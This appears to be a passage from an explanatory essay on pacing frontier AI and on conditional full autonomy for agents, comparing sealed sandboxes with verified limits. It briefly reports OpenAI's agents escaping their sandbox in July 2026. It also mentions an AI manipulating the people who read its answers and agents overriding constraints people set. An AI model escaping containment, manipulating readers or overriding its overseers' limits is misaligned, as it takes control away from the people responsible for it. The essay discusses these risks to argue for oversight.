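In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about pacing progress and promised to make the same commitment.

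Under Amodei's proposal, outside evaluators would examine how a company builds and tests its systems, and a slower pace of development would give them more time. Neither step requires a person to approve an agent's individual actions, so a company could accept both and still run agents at Feng L5. OpenAI's goal and Amodei's proposal are therefore compatible in principle, although a slower industry might reach the goal later than March 2028.

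### Full autonomy under conditions

Two main positions lie between building fully autonomous agents freely and never building them. One is to allow agents to run without user involvement only in sealed environments, as Feng and colleagues suggest may be justified. This is attractive because the developer can learn what an agent does alone without exposing anyone else to its mistakes.

This only works if the environment is properly sealed, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026. The agent's output also has to leave the environment eventually to be of much use. A program written in a sandbox can contain a security flaw that does no harm until somebody installs the program. Even a system that can only answer questions might influence the world by manipulating the people who read the answers, a risk that Gwern's essay takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. So even if an agent works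 alone inside the sandbox, its output still needs a careful check.

The second position is to allow full autonomy outside a sealed environment only after somebody has verified the agent's limits. Mitchell and colleagues call for new ways to verify that agents stay within their intended limits and can't override constraints that people set. An agent that passed would not be fully autonomous by the definition in their introduction, because it couldn't go beyond those constraints, but it could still be at Feng L5.

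Limits that software enforces, such as a spending cap, would be easier to verify than instructions the agent has to interpret. This position would therefore permit full autonomy first in jobs where a few such limits rule out the worst results.

The two positions lead to different rules for an agent that maintains a company's website. Under the first, the agent could write and test code all night without a user, but a person would have to approve the result before it went live. Under the second, the agent could also publish the code, once an independent engineer had confirmed that it couldn't reach customers' data and that the company could restore the old site within minutes, using a button the agent couldn't disable.
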